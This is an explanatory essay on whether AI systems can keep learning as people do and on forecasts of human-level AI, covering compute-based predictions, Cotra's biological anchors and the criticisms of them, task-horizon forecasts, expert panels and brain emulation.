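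Some of the evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeons removed most of his hippocampus in 1953 to treat epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many from his childhood. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept, which is called replay. Rats learned a maze more slowly when Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical stimulation to interrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs than when they applied the same stimulation to other rats at other times.

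The theory can't be the whole explanation, because the mutant mice that Zheng and colleagues studied remembered a maze for weeks without a hippocampus or a neocortex. Other parts of the brain can evidently store some lasting memories. People also forget a great deal, but learning to ride a bicycle rarely makes them worse at walking.

### What deployed models do instead

Most deployed language models keep their weights fixed and adapt in other ways, such as by using the context, the text a model can take into account when it produces its next words. For example, a user can supply the manual for a new machine and immediately ask questions about it. This doesn't overwrite anything the model learned earlier, but the information is lost when the conversation ends unless the program saves it.

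Programs can store notes and return them to the model later. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to let GPT Astra guide a humanoid robot around an unfamiliar kitchen. The system saved images of places the robot had seen and used them to find medicine that was out of view. Physical Intelligence has added short-term and long-term memory to its robot models so that they can carry out tasks that take more than ten minutes, whereas a person's useful memory of a workplace covers years.

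Stored notes resemble the hippocampus's quick record of events, without the slow transfer to the neocortex. Developers make lasting changes by retraining a model, often on a mixture of old and new material, and releasing the new version to everyone, every few months at best. The retrained model doesn't usually learn one customer's habits the way a human assistant would.

### Whether a different design is needed

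Some researchers expect larger models and better memory tools to make up for most of this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that broad training and long contexts may be enough, although he wasn't certain. A model that has already learned most of what a job requires can keep the rest in its context. Figure's results give this view some support. Adding data on human behaviour raised its robots' success rate from 9% to 56%, and their performance rose predictably with the amount of that data.

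Patel had questioned this in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He compared a model that relies on notes to a series of saxophone students. Each student leaves after the first mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next one. However good the notes become, no student learns to play. The comparison is convincing for physical skills and for judgement that people can't easily put into words, but less so for jobs that mostly require knowing facts and procedures, which notes can record well.

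Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, thinks that the design itself is wrong. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). One of his arguments compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes per second, the child has received

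16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about six times as much as 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each. He concludes that machines must learn mainly from watching the world.

The number of bytes a child takes in is a poor measure of what the child learns, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason, though they still have touch and movement, which a text-only model lacks.

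LeCun favours systems that predict what will happen next in an abstract form, without predicting every word or pixel, and choose actions by comparing their predicted results. His former team at Meta built one, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot data. Meta reported that robots using it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new laboratories 65 to 80% of the time. This shows that the approach works for simple tasks, but not that it is better than Figure's, because making a bed is much harder than moving a cup.

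V-JEPA 2 also kept its weights fixed while it controlled the robots, so a different way of predicting the world doesn't by itself provide lifelong learning. A direct test would be to give a system with fixed weights and stored notes the same job as a new employee for a year, and measure how much each improved each month.

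## Forecasts that derive a date from computing power

Researchers disagree about which design, if any, will let machines keep learning as people do. Forecasters have often left that question open and tried to predict when machines will catch up with people by assuming that this will happen once machines have enough computing power.

The usual method is to estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, choose a trend in computer speed or price, and find the year in which the two meet. If the brain performs C_brain operations per second, computers perform C_now, and their speed doubles every d years, then

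wait = d × log₂(C_brain / C_now).

In late 2009 the fastest computer ran at about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Reaching 10¹⁸ would take 9.1 doublings, or about ten years at 13 months per doubling.

The logarithm makes such dates look more reliable than they are. If an estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only 3.3 doublings, or less than four years at that pace. Carlsmith's whole main range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, covers only about 14 years. But the formula gives a date only for the hardware, and the forecaster still has to assume that somebody will have a suitable program by then.

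### Moravec, Kurzweil and Markram

| Forecast | Hardware needed | Expected | Arrived | Further prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second | about 2010 | by 2002 | human-level AI about 2010 | wrong |
| Moravec, 1997 | cheap computer with 10¹⁴ | 2020s | about 2022 | none for the same date | hardware right |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 computer with 10¹⁶ | about 2020 | not yet | machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | not yet due |
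| Markram, 2009 | not stated as one figure | 2019 | – | simulated human brain by 2019 | wrong |
| IBM, 2009 | supercomputer with 10¹⁸ and 4 petabytes | 2019 | 2022 | near real-time human-scale simulation possible | untested |

Hans Moravec based his 1988 estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI on the retina. In the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) credits him with nearly getting the hardware forecast right and says that supercomputers reached the required power in 2008. That date seems too late, because Japan's Earth Simulator already ran at 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002. The supercomputer Moravec forecast for 2010 therefore arrived about eight years early, although nobody knew how to make it think.

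His 1997 forecast for cheap computers was very good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. It can run small language models, but none of them has all of a person's abilities.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast the speed of supercomputers more accurately than that of home computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ operations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, but in that year it bought only about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly 250 times less.

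Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, may still come true. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. But Kurzweil's bet requires two-hour interviews. Even if he wins, his reasoning will have been partly wrong, because he expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain.

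Soon after his Blue Gene computer arrived in 2005, Markram said that the entire human brain "could be simulated within a decade", according to Computerwoche's *Blue brain power*. He also said that a machine of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could simulate nearly a billion simple neurons. At that rate, a brain of 100 billion simple neurons needs about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which the fastest supercomputer reached in 2018. But Markram wanted detailed neurons, and the data for them were missing. In 2015, his group published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The Human Brain Project, a European programme that grew out of his proposal and cost about €600 million, ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

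### IBM's forecast for 2019

IBM's forecast is easier to check because its inputs are public. The faster of the 2009 simulations had 4.5% as many neurons as the human cortex and, by Modha's account, ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine of 0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A full-sized model in real time would therefore need

0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 9.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

or about 10¹⁸. The same scaling turns the machine's 144 terabytes of memory into 3.2 petabytes, which IBM's group raised to 4. The group then extended the trend in the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and arrived at 2019.

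This calculation assumes that the computing power needed grows in proportion to the model's size. It also uses the slowdown of 83 without adjusting for the average firing rate, although that figure was per hertz. At 7 hertz, the same model could need up to seven times as much computing power, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The estimated computing power required had already grown before the forecast. In 2007, Modha estimated that a human-sized model would need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Two years later the estimate was 25 times higher, mainly because the newer models had more detailed synapses and time steps a tenth as long. If computing power doubles every 13 months, the higher requirement takes five more years to reach. Adding further detail, such as neurons with branches, would take longer still.

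The fastest computer in 2019 reached about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a sixth of what IBM's group needed. Japan's Fugaku had enough memory in 2020 but less than half the required speed. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in the United States, met both requirements in May 2022, with 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and about 9 petabytes. Supercomputer speeds had doubled about every 16 months instead of every 13. The forecast was off by three years over a decade, which is respectable for a hardware forecast.

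Since then, researchers have used Frontier for climate models, materials science and training language models, among other things. Nobody appears to have simulated a human-sized cortex in real time on it or any comparable machine. The closest attempt, Lu and colleagues' network, ran far slower than real time and couldn't learn. The full-sized simulation proposed for JUPITER has not happened.

Modha had said only that such a simulation "may become possible", so he wasn't clearly wrong. But anyone who expected human-like learning as soon as the hardware was powerful enough was wrong. The machines that now solve research-level mathematics problems were trained on text and rewards, without a simulated cortex.

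### Cotra's biological anchors

Even with a computer fast enough to run a brain-sized program, someone still has to create the program. In machine learning, this is done by training, which usually takes far more computing than running the finished model for a short time. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had also commissioned Carlsmith's report, based a forecast on training compute.

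Her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, concerned AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In an interview on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as making the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the framework treats computing as a key bottleneck, so forecasters can work with something measurable.

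The method combines four estimates: how much training compute such a system would have needed with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods reduce that amount, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and how much developers will spend. Cotra estimated the training compute from six biological comparisons, or "anchors". Each produced a range, and she averaged the ranges, weighting each by how plausible she found it. She assigned a 10% probability to all six being too low.

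She gave most weight to three anchors based on neural networks. They assume a model that does about as much computing per second as a brain, trained by the methods of 2020. In simplified form,

training compute = FLOP per second of thought × number of examples × seconds per example.

The last quantity is the horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while a plan for a research project may not get any for months. With round figures of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 10¹³ examples, training requires 10²⁹ FLOP for a one-second horizon, 3.6 × 10³² for one hour and about 3 × 10³⁶ for one year. The choice of horizon therefore changes the estimate far more than most disagreements about the brain's speed do.

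Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. She thought it had one chance in ten of arriving by 2031, and nearly four in five of arriving by the end of the century.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra's lowest anchor assumes that training a machine takes about as much computing as a person's brain performs while growing up. A billion seconds is about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s,

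10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

With the ends of Carlsmith's range, the total is 10²² or 10²⁶.

These figures can be compared with the training compute of actual models. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to run the network forward and four for backpropagation. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

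Developers no longer publish these details for most leading models, so the other figures in the table are estimates by Epoch AI. They could easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay, quotes the estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last three columns show each total divided by one human lifetime.

| Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁵ | Lifetimes at 10¹⁷ |
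|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, AI models had passed the middle version of the anchor by 2023. xAI's Grok 4 passed the highest version. None of these models made the economy grow ten times faster, and none learns a job over several months as a new employee does. So a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough by itself to produce a human-like learner with current methods.

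The models also differed from a growing child in their data, their lack of a body and their fixed weights after training, so it doesn't follow that machines simply need more computing. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the lifetime calculation leaves out evolution's contribution.

Cotra hadn't expected the plain calculation to work, and she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. She assumed that early machines would be less efficient than brains, which raised her central estimate for the anchor to about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the largest training runs grow 3.6-fold each year, developers will reach 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027.

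Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) highlights a weakness in that adjustment. Cotra estimated that machines were about 300 times less efficient than brains, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Learning algorithms improved greatly over that time, so the comparisons can't show how good they were in 2020.

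### The evolution anchor

Cotra's highest anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system in human ancestry, on the assumption that a search on that scale would be enough to find intelligence again. She assumed a billion years of evolution, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, with 10²¹ animals alive at a time. Most were tiny creatures like roundworms, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s. The total is

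10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Alexander's 2026 retrospective gives 10⁴⁵, which seems to be a mistake. The number is very uncertain in any case. Simulating a worm's 300 neurons with Izhikevich's equations takes about 4 × 10⁶ FLOP/s, and using that figure would multiply the total by 400.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* objects that a worm's computations have no bearing on how humans evolved, and that an anchor made up mostly of worms should cast doubt on the rest of the report. This is convincing if the anchor is a best guess, but less so if it's an upper limit, because evolution did go through all those animals to produce the few that mattered. Even an upper limit could be too low, because the calculation leaves out the animals' surroundings, which a computer would also have to simulate. Intelligence may also have evolved through luck, and only a species that such luck produced could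 make the estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reviewed the criticisms and proposed an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

In practice, the anchor is too high to be much of a limit. It is 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4, so computing power growing 3.6-fold a year would take about 26 years to reach it, if that growth could be funded.

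### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks no improvement to the anchors could make the method work. In his 2021 essay, he argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no comparable graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

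Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation too differently for a forecast to rest on comparing amounts of it. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of operations at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another in that second, which allows methods that no brain could use.

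The analogy is a strong argument against treating the brain's computing power as a requirement. It is a weaker argument against treating that power as evidence, because energy is cheap and never limited early AI, while a lack of computing power clearly limited neural networks.

Yudkowsky also tests the forecast against the past. Cotra assumed that better methods halve the computing needed for a fixed task every two to three years, which would make methods only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The techniques of 2006 could then have matched any AI system of 2021 if given 50 times as much computing as that system used, which he finds absurd. He thinks researchers will keep finding new approaches, so an estimate based on today's approach is predictably too high. He also cites Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which is the joke that forecasts of human-level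 AI always put it 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose, which was to give a rough upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. He argued that if developers could build it by brute force in 2050, they will probably have built it by then, by that route or a cheaper one. A new approach would make the date earlier without making the limit wrong. Karnofsky also defended Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010 or 2020, which he thought looked far better than the common view that it was nowhere near.

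Cotra had anticipated part of the objection in her report. She wrote that her model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because data and testing could hold developers back, and underestimated it in the long term, because somebody would probably find another path to it. She therefore treated the model's results as a rough central estimate, which is harder to defend than Karnofsky's upper limit because it requires the errors in both directions to be about equal.

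An upper limit also holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and guessed that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, but their developers also used reinforcement learning and let the models reason at length before answering, so the result doesn't clearly support either side.

### How the forecast has aged

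In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her dates earlier, giving a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had previously imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could quickly develop the remaining abilities.

Comments on that post raised a problem with Cotra's method. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, had found a more efficient balance between a language model's size and the amount of its training data. Cotra's method set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the new balance meant more data, more computing and a later date. One commenter objected that learning to train models more efficiently should bring AI closer. The odd result comes from using the brain to set the model's size,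 as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared the model's assumptions with what had happened. Alexander discusses both in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing, which counts both extra hardware and better methods, to grow 3.6-fold each year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold each year, with computing growing 3.6-fold and methods becoming 3 times as efficient.

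Effective computing would increase by a factor of 10¹² in 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but in less than 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the true rate was closer to 200%. She had said she spent the least time on this part. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match one 2012 network had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, which also helps to explain why Yudkowsky's test against the past gave an absurd result. With the corrected numbers, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

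Alexander concludes that the method was nearly right but that one bad input made the forecast wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* replies that forecasts should be judged by whether they were correct, and that Yudkowsky's did much better than Cotra's. It uses a simple calculation to show when rough estimates can work. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product will typically be off by a factor of less than five. But if one of the numbers is a guess about something nobody understands, the error has no such limit, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help.

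Yudkowsky later argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy's long timelines had shaped its funding and drowned out better views. One commenter, who had worked at a research centre Open Philanthropy funded, called the anchors a poor way to predict timelines but better than any alternative. The commenter also thought Open Philanthropy looked good in hindsight for taking even a modest chance of early AI seriously when almost nobody else did.

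Much of this debate compares an old forecast with newer ones. As of October 2026, AI has not made the economy grow ten times faster, so a median of either 2030 or 2052 could still turn out to be right. Cotra's assumed growth rate has proved much too low over the past six years. The evidence so far also counts against Yudkowsky's expectation of a completely different approach, since the leading systems are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent.

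### Task horizons, research automation and expert panels

Forecasters now have capable systems to measure, so they rely less on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much additional effective computing power developers need before AI reaches a milestone called the Automated Coder. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the group's timelines slightly.

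A simple version of the calculation starts with a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches that length around May 2027. At seven months per doubling, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it does so in early 2028.

This calculation can be tested sooner than the biological anchors, because it can be checked against each new model within months. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts about software engineering already looked much too conservative by March. But someone still has to guess which horizon is long enough, and the calculation assumes that success on well-defined software tasks carries over to less tidy work.

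Forecasts of rapid progress after that point depend on how much AI can speed up research. The main uncertainty is whether research is limited more by people or by computers. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments. AI that makes the coding ten times faster cuts the total time by 45%, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 update made a similar objection, pointing out that some of the most surprising benchmark results had come from fairly simple methods and a great deal of computing.

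Expert panels give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") when artificial general intelligence would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

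The mid-2028 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the Automated Coder only has to replace programmers. But much of the gap reflects real disagreement, because AI Futures expects automated programmers to speed up all later progress, while the panel's dates allow two more decades for overcoming obstacles. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to expect the panel's dates to become earlier.

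### When a human brain might run on a computer

Forecasts of human brain emulation need different inputs, because an emulation has to copy a brain, not just match its abilities. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million-dollar computer would be fast enough to emulate a human brain. They gave 2019 for a model of spiking neurons, which they estimated would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and 2033 for a model that includes voltages and ion channels, which would need 10²² FLOP/s. The first date has passed, but at the price Carlsmith used in 2020, a million dollars bought 100 V100 chips, which together perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the spiking model would need.

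Maximilian Schons, one of the researchers behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, writes in a 2026 essay for Asimov Press that he found the idea of a human brain on a computer absurd in 2023. He now expects the first one "likely in the next few decades", and he thinks emulations of fruit flies or young fish could arrive within years.

His optimism depends mostly on the cost of mapping brains. At the $1.40 per neuron that he hopes for in mice, a human connectome would cost about $120 billion. To bring that down to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to halve about seven more times. It has halved roughly every five years since the first worm map in 1986, so at that pace this would take about 37 years.

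"The next few decades" is therefore plausible for the map, provided that the cheap mouse connectome is completed as planned. Storage is also a problem. The Wellcome Trust expected images of a mouse brain to fill 500 petabytes, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume. A map alone would not be an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, so more money and staff could speed up progress considerably.

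The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations could come before human-level AI. He had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, human-level AI would take two to four centuries. Progress since then makes emulations coming first look unlikely. If AI Futures is even roughly right, very capable AI will arrive decades before anyone emulates a human brain. Even the expert panel's dates fall near the early end of Schons's range.

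Earlier AI would probably speed up emulation. Programs already do much of the tracing that made connectomes expensive, and better ones could design microscopes and fit models to recordings. They could do less to speed up slow laboratory work, such as recording an animal while it learns over several weeks, although more laboratories could work in parallel.

Capable AI would also remove one reason for emulating brains. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer, by giving it some human ways of thinking and human values. He is now less sure that this will help, because AI is developing so quickly. He still finds the scientific and medical reasons convincing, such as testing treatments on a simulated brain before trying them on a patient.
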